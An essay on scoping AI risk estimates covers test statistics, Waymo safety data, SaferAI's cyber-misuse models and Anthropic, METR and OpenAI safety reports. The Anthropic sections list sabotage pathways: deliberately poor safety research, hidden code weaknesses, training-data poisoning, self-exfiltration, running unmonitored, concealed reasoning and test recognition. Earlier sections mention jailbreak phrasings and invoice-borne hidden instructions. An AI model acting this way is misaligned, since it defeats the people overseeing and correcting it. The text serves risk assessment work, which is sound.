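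The failure rate may also differ between testing and use. Say that 1% of the test invoices, or 3,000 of them, were in a foreign currency, and that all of the agent's failures would happen on invoices like these. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate on foreign invoices could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If foreign invoices then make up 5% of real use, the overall rate could be

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{5}{100{,}000}$$

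which is five times the bound from the test and allows 500 failures a year. In general, if a risky type of input is five times as common in use as in testing, the bound can rise as much as fivefold. And if a type of input never appeared in the test at all, the test puts no limit on how often the agent fails on it.

Conditions on the computer can differ between testing and use, as well as the inputs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* points out that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. A firm that replays its invoices on a clean test machine may therefore miss failures that would occur on a busy one. This is a good reason to begin with a trial on live payments under a low cap, which tests the system in actual use.

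### Catastrophes are too rare to count

The numbers get much worse when the failure in question is a catastrophe. Suppose a decision-maker wants to show that a system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in a year. If the system handles 10 million calls a year, the chance per call has to be below

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30 billion clean calls, or 3,000 years of normal use.

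A smaller class needs less testing because fewer calls mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If the system handled only 10,000 calls a year, 30 million clean test calls would be enough, and a developer might manage that with automated tests. But a developer that wants to sell its model widely can't benefit much from limiting its use.

Using Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid the problem. Imagine someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After seeing *n* clean calls, this person should give the next *n* calls a probability of

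$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

of also being clean. So 300,000 clean calls would justify only even odds on another 300,000. Someone could claim more by starting with a favourable opinion, but then most of the confidence would come from the opinion and not from the test.

Engineers ran into this limit decades ago, when they began using computers to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Showing this at 95% confidence by flying alone would take about 340,000 aircraft-years without such a failure. No aircraft gets that much flying before it is approved, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

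Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined other possible sources of evidence for extremely high reliability. One could extrapolate from how quickly failures have become rarer as programmers fixed bugs, calculate the reliability of the whole system from that of its parts, or point to good engineering practice. They found that each kind of evidence has its own limits and that, although combining them supports somewhat stronger claims, there was no known way to validate extremely high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. In a retrospective twenty years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they describe how every form of argument ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

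Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether having separate teams write several versions of a program would avoid the problem, since a disaster would then require all the versions to fail at once. In the example here, the firm could have a second model check every payment. If each model fails once in 100,000 calls and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion calls, which is the rate required above. But the failures may not be independent, because two models that share training data or blind spots may fail on the same invoices. To rule this out by testing, the firm would have to look for joint failures, which again takes about 30 billion calls.

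The limit appears quickly even for events as common as road deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are somewhat better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, would take billions of miles.

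Testing can't get very far towards 1 in 10 billion, so a case for such a low rate has to get most of the way by other means, and a ceiling on harm is the most promising one. Go back to the 300,000 clean calls, which allow up to 100 failures a year. Suppose a failure could lead to catastrophe only if the agent also got past a hard limit on what it can do, and suppose that limit gives way once in every 100,000 failures. Then the chance of catastrophe is

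$$100 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

a year, which was the target. The test of the model supplied half of the required factor of 10 billion, and the limit had to supply the other half. If the tolerable risk were 1 in a million, the limit would have to supply a thousand times more, because nobody is going to run a thousand times as many tests.

This has the same form as the calculation with two models, so the same objection about independence applies. A capable agent that is trying to do harm may also be looking for a way around the limit, and then the two failures happen together. But people can have better reasons to trust a limit than to trust a second model. For example, a bank's refusal to overdraw an account is a simple rule in conventional software. Engineers can read the code, and it works the same way whatever the agent's reason for making the payment. The best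 limit is to have no dangerous connection at all. Even then, the argument for the limit might be flawed, which Ord and colleagues' formula allows for.

Other industries do roughly the same. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. They think AI needs both too, but that today's models are too opaque to supply the guarantees, so they call for research into provably safe AI. Until such AI exists, limits on affordances are probably the closest substitute. These limits guarantee much less than a proof about the model would, because they cover only what the model does through the restricted channels.

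### Driving inside a stated domain

The best evidence that a narrow scope can make risk measurable comes from automated driving. A driverless taxi company's operational design domain, the set of conditions its cars are designed to drive in, might cover only certain streets in certain cities. The car's software and the company's control of the service keep trips inside that domain. By contrast, a driver can often switch on a driver-assistance system where it wasn't designed to work.

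Self-driving cars show all four effects of narrowing. Police and regulators have records of how people crash, so the list of hazards is long but mostly familiar. Testing resembles use because much of it takes place on the same streets. A car can hurt only the people in and near it, which limits the harm from any one crash (though not from a fault that affects every car at once). Someone nearly always notices a crash that injures a person.

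Waymo, which runs such a taxi service in several American cities, has used this to compare its cars with human drivers. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars drove through January 2025 without anyone behind the wheel. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that federal regulators require. For the human benchmark, they used crash data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places. A national average would have been a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads that the taxis didn't use.

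Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark. For crashes between vehicles at junctions, the number with any reported injury was 96% lower. The 85% figure has a wide margin of error because serious crashes are rare, but it was statistically significant. Waymo employees did the analysis, so readers may question their choice of benchmark, but outsiders can look up the crash reports and construct a different one.

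The same data can't yet show much about deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over 56.7 million miles, so they would have a better than even chance of causing none. Even if the cars caused no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound would be about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. It would be surprising if cars that cause far fewer serious injuries killed more people. But this inference from injuries to deaths would fail if a rare fault killed people without first causing a series of lesser injuries.

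Waymo also changed its software while collecting these miles, so the result applies to a series of versions rather than to the one on the road today. This may not matter much for a car company that makes gradual improvements. But AI developers often replace a model with one that has quite different abilities, and old test results are then weaker evidence about the new system.

The second premise holds for injuries inside Waymo's domain, and the evidence is about as good as one could hope for. Collecting it took tens of millions of miles of driving on public roads. Society also had to tolerate the risk of injuries in the meantime, as it already does with human drivers. People would not accept a similar trial of a system that might cause a catastrophe.

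### When users want the system to fail

The statistics above treat the situations a system meets as draws from a fixed distribution, even if nobody knows exactly what that distribution is. For driving, this assumption relies on most road users wanting to avoid a crash. It does not hold when someone wants to misuse an AI model, because that person chooses inputs to make the model fail.

Suppose only one in a billion possible ways of phrasing a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries phrasings at random will almost certainly never find it. But once one user finds it and posts it online, it may work for everyone who copies it, and the failure rate on harmful requests can jump from almost nothing to almost 100% without any change in the model. The earlier rate accurately described the test but couldn't predict this jump.

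An attacker can succeed through persistence alone. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, an attacker who automates 100,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300,000 attempts, the number in the firm's clean test, the chance is 95%. An attacker who learns from the model's replies, as the adaptive attack in Lee and colleagues' experiment did, may need far fewer attempts.

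This problem also affects the payment agent, although its users are the firm's own staff. A fraudulent supplier who discovers a hidden instruction that works can put it in every invoice. Replaying last year's invoices wouldn't reveal this risk, since last year's suppliers had no AI agent to deceive.

Narrowing the class still helps against deliberate misuse. If only vetted people can use a system, there are fewer attackers. A limit on the number of requests slows brute force, and the ceiling on harm applies to malicious failures as well as accidental ones, as long as the harm can't bypass whatever enforces it. But narrowing can't make past tests representative of future use when people are trying to break the system. The estimate then also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and how long they keep going, which can't be learned from testing the model.

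### Building an estimate out of the steps of an attack

One response is to estimate the overall rate from its parts instead of measuring it directly. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, has tried this for cyber attacks. Its methodology paper by Murray and colleagues sets out the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

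This narrows the scope by threat model, the route from AI to a harm, instead of by deployment. Murray and colleagues sort attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and how. They then pick combinations that are realistic, have often happened before and seem likely to become worse with AI. For each one they estimate the harm in a year as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

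They begin with a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. The scenario that they studied in most depth involves groups of about ten experienced criminals who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and then encrypt their files for ransom. Using industry surveys and reports of past attacks, Murray and colleagues put the number of such groups at 10, with 200 attempts each per year. They divided an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, and estimated the chance of success at each step for an attacker who had got through the one before. Multiplying these gave a 6.4% chance that an attack would succeed. At about $0.8 million of damage per success, the total is

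$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{m} \approx \$102\text{m}$$

a year. As a check, they worked out what this would mean for the criminals. Each would bring in about $210,000 in ransoms before costs, which they found plausible, if unexceptional by the standards of a Western security professional.

The next step is to work out what AI changes, but there is no direct data on this, so Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is built on 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers then asked experts how each number in the model, such as the criminals' chance of getting into the company's systems, would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

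Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their best guesses and ranges, discussed them, and then gave a second set. Each expert estimated ten numbers at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 judgements per round. The process is so slow and expensive that Murray and colleagues used it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. A computer simulation then drew values from all these ranges many thousands of times to get a range for the total.

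For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave these results:

| | Best estimate without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.28m to $1.84m |
| Total damage a year, with ransoms | $102m | $8.8m to $1.75bn |

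The upper end of the range for total damage is about 200 times the lower end. The range also includes the estimate without AI, so it doesn't rule out that AI made no difference. If a regulator had decided to act when the damage from this kind of attack passed $500 million a year, it couldn't use the model to determine whether that had happened. The range is so wide because the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of success are each uncertain by a factor of between 8 and 35, and multiplying them carries much of that uncertainty into the total.

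The human experts' estimates made the uncertainty look even larger. Language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans therefore predicted a much bigger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times bigger, and gave more weight to extreme outcomes. Some of their answers were careless. One expert gave a number that was a third of the starting figure, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks.

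In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to lower the risk from espionage by the most capable states and from ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that an AI tool might mislead or slow down attackers who were already very skilled. However, they also tended to give narrower ranges than for a world without AI, cutting off some of the high values. That alone lowers the average, so the apparent fall in risk is at least partly an artefact. Murray and colleagues say that people shouldn't use the numbers directly for decisions yet, and that comparisons between scenarios are more useful.

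Better data would reduce some of this uncertainty. Attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks, so even the figures without AI are uncertain. The link between benchmarks and crime is also weak in places. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the size of a ransom because it includes cryptography puzzles, but they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Their AI figures are also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

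Even with perfect data about the past, other problems would remain. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will take them up, and companies that lose money will spend more on defence. In the models, defences stay fixed and attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. Both assumptions raise the estimate. But experts find it hard to judge the chance of extremely costly attacks, and if they underestimate it, the estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't work for entirely new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium plant, the starting rate is zero, and it stays at zero after any percentage increase.

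It might be better to ask experts for the total directly, since they could account for things the model leaves out, such as how defenders would respond. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closer to this by asking forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop exploits of elite quality. Their median estimates of the yearly damage from worms (programs that spread from computer to computer on their own) rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This range is far narrower than SaferAI's, but it is a range of medians, which can be close together even when the individual forecasters are very unsure. The respondents also disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would best reduce the risk.

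SaferAI's approach has the advantage of showing people where they disagree. Experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, but if they disagree about the number of criminal groups, they can look for evidence. This makes the estimate easier to criticise and improve, though the total may still be too uncertain to act on even after people check every step. So for deliberate attacks, the second premise is at best a hope that future models will be better.

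While building their risk models, Murray and colleagues often had to make a scenario more specific to estimate it accurately. They acknowledge that this made it harder to say how AI changes cyber risk as a whole, which someone deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know. Covering more of the total risk with the same accuracy would take many more risk models. Even with nine, the boundaries between scenarios were awkward. In one scenario, criminals steal passwords and sell them to other criminals, but most of the damage happens only after the sale, in attacks that belong to a different scenario.

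## How scope is set in published AI safety cases and risk reports

Murray and colleagues had to decide which attacks their models would cover. A developer arguing that its own system is safe faces a similar decision, and in 2024 researchers began to propose how to make it. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that the developer first state which AI systems it wants to deploy and in what setting, and then which outcomes would be unacceptable. Next, the developer has to justify its assumptions about the setting, for instance by giving evidence that a customer will follow a safety procedure the argument relies on. The developer considers what the AI might do only after these steps.

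This approach requires an argument for the setting too. The firm would have to show that its staff assistant is "text-only" rather than just call it that.

Later that year, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Marie Buhl and colleagues listed scope as a basic component of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. They also warned that frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, tend to require a wide scope. The safety case for a railway signal can describe the line where the signal will be installed. But customers decide what to use a frontier model for, many of them after the developer has finished its safety case. A narrow safety case may therefore leave out much of the model's real use, while a wide one faces most of the difficulties of a global estimate.

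### Constrained claims and envelope claims

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and similar arguments. Because a system's safety depends on its context, the paper recommends conditional claims that state the context, the boundaries of control and any assumptions about what the system can do.

A constrained claim, one type in their classification, holds that a system is safe within stated limits. The firm might claim that its payment agent is safe as long as it has one account, a payment cap and no way to run code. An envelope claim adds that if the system leaves its limits, someone will notice and respond.

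The difference can be large. In the earlier example, the text-only assistant's one-in-a-million risk grew to about 51 in a million once the firm allowed for the chance that some team would connect it to the payment system. If the firm would discover and cut nine out of ten such connections before they did any harm, the risk falls to

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{6}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

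The firm needs more evidence for the envelope claim, though. It has to show that the alarm goes off when someone connects the assistant, and that whoever receives it acts in time. A weekly review of connected tools might be quick enough to prevent slow losses from small errors, but it wouldn't stop a single large payment on the first afternoon. The 90% also has to hold for an agent trying to avoid the alarm, not only for careless employees.

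### What Anthropic's pilot report covers

The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), which assesses the company's model Claude Opus 4, is one of the most detailed published examples. Anthropic wrote it as practice for the kind of argument it expected to need under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, once a model became capable enough at AI research. It had already determined that Opus 4 was not that capable, so no decision depended on the result.

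Anthropic limited the report to "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out threats in which people's deliberate wrongdoing plays a central role, such as a terrorist building a weapon with Claude's help. It also left out milder misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without doing the job. Sabotage is somewhat broader than loss of control, because a model's actions could contribute to a catastrophe in which humans never lose control of AI.

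The report left out misuse, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post that announced it, that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with high-stakes misuse by humans. The report added an assessment of a cause of risk that Anthropic had studied less. However, dividing risk by cause makes harms with more than one cause hard to classify. Suppose an employee switches off a safeguard to save time or hide a mistake, and a misaligned model then takes advantage. The harm requires both, so an analyst who studies only one may underestimate it.

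Anthropic then described nine pathways by which sabotage could lead towards a catastrophe. For each, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the most difficult action would be:

| Pathway | Setting | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor work across much of safety research | Anthropic | High | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Anthropic | Low | High |
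| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Anthropic | Low | High |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Anthropic | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Anthropic | Low | Low |
| Copying a model to an outside server and running it there | Anthropic | Low | High |
| Running unmonitored on the company's own computers | Anthropic | Moderate | High |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Other developers | Varied | Varied |
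| Distorting the decisions of major governments | Governments | High | Moderate |

These judgements determine which evidence is relevant. Opus 4 often made obvious mistakes on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, which is evidence against it carrying out a complex plan. Anthropic also found no stable dangerous goals in the model, which is evidence against any plan that requires it to misbehave repeatedly. Leaking secrets requires neither skill nor persistence, and Anthropic considered it the pathway it had done least to rule out, though it is also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

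Leaks count as a route to catastrophe only because Anthropic assumes that its own success makes an AI catastrophe less likely. A critic who thinks Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race might leave this pathway out, or even count some leaks as reducing the risk. So the scope of the estimate depends partly on a view about Anthropic's effect on AI risk, which no test of Opus 4 could settle.

Each of the nine pathways ends in an intermediate event, such as a corrupted experiment or a model running on someone else's server, rather than in a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that nearly all the risk in question would have to pass through one of these events or something like them. This makes the problem more manageable, because the company can study how a model might corrupt an experiment without forecasting a catastrophe several years later. But it doesn't show how likely a corrupted experiment is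 to lead to a catastrophe.

### Why the report concentrates on Anthropic and governments

Seven of the nine pathways are inside Anthropic, and the company gives several reasons. Its own staff will probably be the first to give its models many of the most powerful affordances. A model there is close to large amounts of computing power and has more reason to consider its own preservation than a model elsewhere. Sabotage at an AI developer could also have the greatest effect on the future of AI.

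Anthropic says that a "substantial fraction" of the total catastrophic risk comes from use inside the company, and that governments account for a large majority of the rest. Very different splits seem consistent with this. Suppose governments account for 80% of what remains after Anthropic's own use. If its own use accounts for 80% of the total, governments account for 16% and everybody else for 4%. If its own use accounts for 30%, governments account for 56% and everybody else for 14%. In the second case, more than half the risk comes from government use, but only one of the nine pathways is devoted to it.

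Anthropic also offers less evidence about outside settings. For governments, it relies heavily on them being slow to adopt new technology and not giving Opus 4 much influence over important decisions. For other AI developers, it points to its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to develop competing frontier models, but it admits that privacy limits its ability to enforce this. It expects most of their use to be small-scale testing or casual work. The claim about these settings largely depends on such assumptions, which may well have been true in 2025 but concern organisations that Anthropic controls much less than its own offices.

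Ordinary business customers and members of the public get even less attention. Customers who build on Claude can connect it to any tools they like, and they may not tell the model or Anthropic what those tools do in the real world. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the risk harder to measure and manage, but says it wasn't a major factor in giving these users lower priority. A better reason is that most customers could only give a model less powerful affordances than Anthropic could.

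Anthropic claimed that the same general evidence would go a long way towards ruling out any severe kind of sabotage, including kinds missing from its list of pathways, which it did not claim was complete. This is a clever way to deal with completeness uncertainty, because if a model can't carry out long plans reliably or hide what it is doing, we can be fairly confident that it will fail at a complex plan that nobody has thought of yet. The argument weakens as models become more capable, and it never offered much reassurance about simple plans.

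### Conditions that would void the claim

The pilot report also has a table of 13 claims on which its conclusion depends, with examples of events that would call each one into doubt. Some of them are:

| What has to remain true | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every model in wide use | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, unless the change is a very small patch |
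| Progress between models is gradual | A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last one covered |
| The audit methods suit the model's abilities | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| The sabotage tests would detect dangerous abilities | A new method more than halves Opus 4's failure rate on one of them |
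| People take part in critical safety work | A model does nearly all of such a job and no expert regularly reviews it properly |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions | Credible reports emerge that a government with access to Claude relies on any language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Anthropic learns that one does and can't or doesn't stop it |

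A table like this makes the scope much easier to check. Anthropic knows how much training it has given a model, so it can tell when it has passed the fivefold limit. The exception for small patches is also exact, because it covers only changes that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning's computing power. The limits on use by outsiders are vaguer, because someone would have to decide what counts as "heavy" reliance by a government. Anthropic might also learn of such reliance only from the news.

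The claim in the entry on governments is about reliance on Claude, but reliance on another company's model alone would call it into doubt. This is a useful precaution because if officials were already handing important decisions to a rival's chatbot, the assumption that governments adopt AI slowly would look wrong, and Anthropic could reconsider before they did the same with Claude.

Overall, the pilot's claim is somewhere between a constrained claim and an envelope claim. Anthropic states the limits and lists signs that would indicate a breach, but its response would mostly be to investigate and revise the report. Readers would then know that the old estimate no longer applies, which is useful, though this wouldn't by itself make the model safer. The entry on other AI developers is closer to a true envelope claim because it includes enforcing the ban on that use.

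Anthropic applied the conditions to models it released after Opus 4. It found that Opus 4.1 was within scope, because it expected the model to behave much like Opus 4 given how it was built, and a lighter audit raised no greater concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were outside the scope, because Sonnet was more capable and both models were more likely than Opus 4 to recognise that they were being tested.

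Anthropic concluded that its argument would need at least minor changes before it could apply to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, but it did not conclude that either model was dangerous. It had released both before it finished the report on 26 October 2025, so the report was already out of date for the company's two newest models when it appeared. This is a drawback of setting strict limits when models change every few months. The alternative would have been to apply an argument based on Opus 4 to models that it might not fit.

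### A narrow scope without a number

The pilot report leaves out misuse, most users and most models, and has a long list of conditions. Even so, Anthropic concluded only that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Its staff did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability, and they couldn't confidently rank the pathways by expected harm.

This matters for the second premise in the case for scoped estimates, that people can check some estimates well enough to base a decision on them. A reader who would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, but not a 1 in 1,000 chance, can't tell from the words "very low" whether the risk is acceptable, and two readers who agree with the whole report could still disagree about it.

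The problem comes largely from how Anthropic chose the scope. Waymo operates its taxis under conditions where they can drive safely and people can count the injuries. Anthropic instead concentrated on the setting where it expected the most risk. Its models have more powerful affordances inside the company than almost anywhere else, so the scope doesn't keep the potential harm low. The risk also can't be measured by counting catastrophes caused by sabotage, because there haven't been any.

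Narrowing the scope let Anthropic examine its own code, computers and staff practices in detail. The scope was also a good choice if the aim was to leave as little sabotage risk as possible outside the estimate. A developer that wanted a precise number could have chosen a chatbot with no tools, but the result would have been less relevant to sabotage. The deployments that contribute most to catastrophic risk are often the ones where that risk is hardest to measure.

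The lack of a number is also not a reason to dismiss the report. A published average of staff votes on a probability would have looked more precise than their understanding justified. Critics can examine the list of conditions, and Anthropic can use it to decide when to reassess.

### What METR said about the scope

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument at Anthropic's request and saw some non-public material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. It also agreed that showing a low risk on all nine pathways would indicate a low risk of sabotage overall, that Opus 4.1 was within the scope, and that the conclusion would hold for other models that met the conditions.

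METR's main complaint about the scope concerned one of Anthropic's supporting claims, that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on complex tasks. METR wanted to know which tasks count as complex, and suggested stating the limit as a length of task, for example by claiming that the model can't hide what it is doing on a task that would take a person an hour. Without such a limit, people may apply the claim too widely. METR did not think the claim held for simple reasoning, such as recognising a test or keeping quiet about a misaligned goal.

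The complexity ratings in the table of pathways have a similar problem. Anthropic rated sabotaging important safety research as highly complex and poisoning training data as moderately complex, but METR found no clear explanation of how it reached those ratings. The difficulty depends on a company's precautions, and METR warned that current models might already be capable of sabotage at a company that took none. The ratings therefore apply to Anthropic as it was in 2025 and may not carry over to a less careful developer using the same model.

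METR also thought that Anthropic had missed part of one hazard. Because people still took part in all critical safety research, Anthropic thought a model doing deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. Like the balance in the payment agent's account, this limit applies to only one kind of damage. METR replied that a model could also influence which direction a team takes. If it persuaded researchers to spend a year on an unpromising idea, the year would be lost even if every experiment ran on time.

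METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim for Opus 4 is careful but unclear about its own scope. Its summary describes the claim as covering both internal and external use, and agrees that the risk is low. Its detailed assessment agrees that the risk from "internal usage" is very low. A reader who combined the broader scope of the first statement with the lower risk in the second would conclude that METR had found a very low risk from all use of Opus 4, which is a stronger claim than either statement makes.

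### From one model to the whole company

Anthropic continued to assess individual models in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR planned a second review to cover the changes. An outside reviewer's approval applies only to the version of the argument that was reviewed.

That February, Anthropic also widened the scope of its reporting. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced regular Risk Reports on the company's models as a group, and Anthropic published the first that month. It still reported on single models too. In April, it assessed Claude Mythos Preview under the new policy and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Without the comparison, readers would not know that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, because the label "very low" had not changed.

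Anthropic's second company-wide report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August 2026. It covers February to July and includes models that the company had not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of these, which Anthropic calls "Model 2", appears to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. An estimate limited to public products would have left out Model 2. If Anthropic is right that the greatest risk of sabotage comes from its own use of its models, a model that never leaves the company could account for much of the total.

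Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has three main threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Some readers count four, because Anthropic treats new kinds of weapon separately from known ones. Axios reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the other changes. The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose, though not above "low", after Anthropic found that it had run contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes this gap. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic seemed less sure of it because its models had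 become too capable for its best tests.

It is hard to tell how much of the change in the misalignment rating came from a change in risk. Between the two reports, Anthropic developed new models, its staff used them in new ways, and it learned more about how they behave. Each of these could have justified a higher rating. The incidents suggest that new evidence caused at least part of the change, but separating the causes would require estimates for the same models and uses at both dates.

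Comparisons with the pilot are even harder. Anthropic called the misalignment risk "very low" both for Opus 4 in 2025 and for the whole company in February 2026, although the risk from all of a company's models must be at least as great as the risk from any one of them. Both ratings may have been correct, since "very low" can cover a wide range of probabilities, but readers can learn little from them about the effect of a wider scope. With numbers, readers could at least have seen whether the second risk was larger than the first.

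The wider report also keeps much of the pilot's emphasis. Its section on misalignment is mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic gives about a page to its other models and another to harm from external use, which it calls "unlikely compared with internal usage". This emphasis may be reasonable if the most capable models in the most powerful positions account for most of the risk. But covering "all of the company's models" doesn't mean that Anthropic examined each of them equally closely.

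In other ways, Anthropic widened its argument about misalignment. It now separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where people give a model harmful aims on purpose, is low. The pilot probably ruled this out by excluding deliberate human wrongdoing. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, which it chose not to argue about its list of pathways in 2025. This change makes sense because a complete list matters more for more capable models. The pilot could rely on Opus 4's general weakness to cover pathways that nobody had listed, but more capable models offer less of that protection.

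Still, the list of threat models is short for a report about a whole company. For example, it has no separate entry for political manipulation or for criminals who use Claude to break into computers. The company-wide scope can include a new product or a new group of customers, but it would still leave out most of the harm they might cause in these ways.

An outside review may cover less than the company's own report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers only that section of the August report. The title makes this clear, but a headline such as "METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Report" would suggest that METR had also checked the sections on weapons and automated research.

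### OpenAI's reviews by stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the problem by the stages of a model's life. Researchers first keep a new model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. During internal deployment, staff use the model while OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. During external deployment, the last stage, the company also has to protect against misuse by the public. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

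Each stage is roughly a deployment class, with its own users, tools and safeguards. The order makes sense because it limits the harm a model can do while people know the least about it. OpenAI can also leave public misuse to a later review, since the model can't reach the public until it passes that review. This is one way to satisfy the fourth premise in the case for scoped estimates, which allows an estimate to leave out a risk that somebody assesses separately.

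At each review, OpenAI has to predict how the model will behave in the next stage. When it decides whether staff may use a model, most of its evidence comes from a sandbox, where the model had fewer tools and interacted with fewer people. Good behaviour there is weaker evidence of what the model will do with an employee's access to company systems. The same problem arises before public release, because millions of people may then try things that no employee thought of. OpenAI can reduce the problem by widening access gradually within each stage, but some of the evidence it needs will only exist after the model has entered the next one.

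Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a review before internal deployment, which its August report describes. But its Risk Reports cover many models over the same period, while OpenAI's staged reviews follow one model through several settings. This makes the Risk Reports better suited to judging the company's total risk at a given time, and staged reviews better suited to stopping a particular model before it gets more access. A company that used only staged reviews could approve ten models in turn without assessing whether their combined risk was acceptable.

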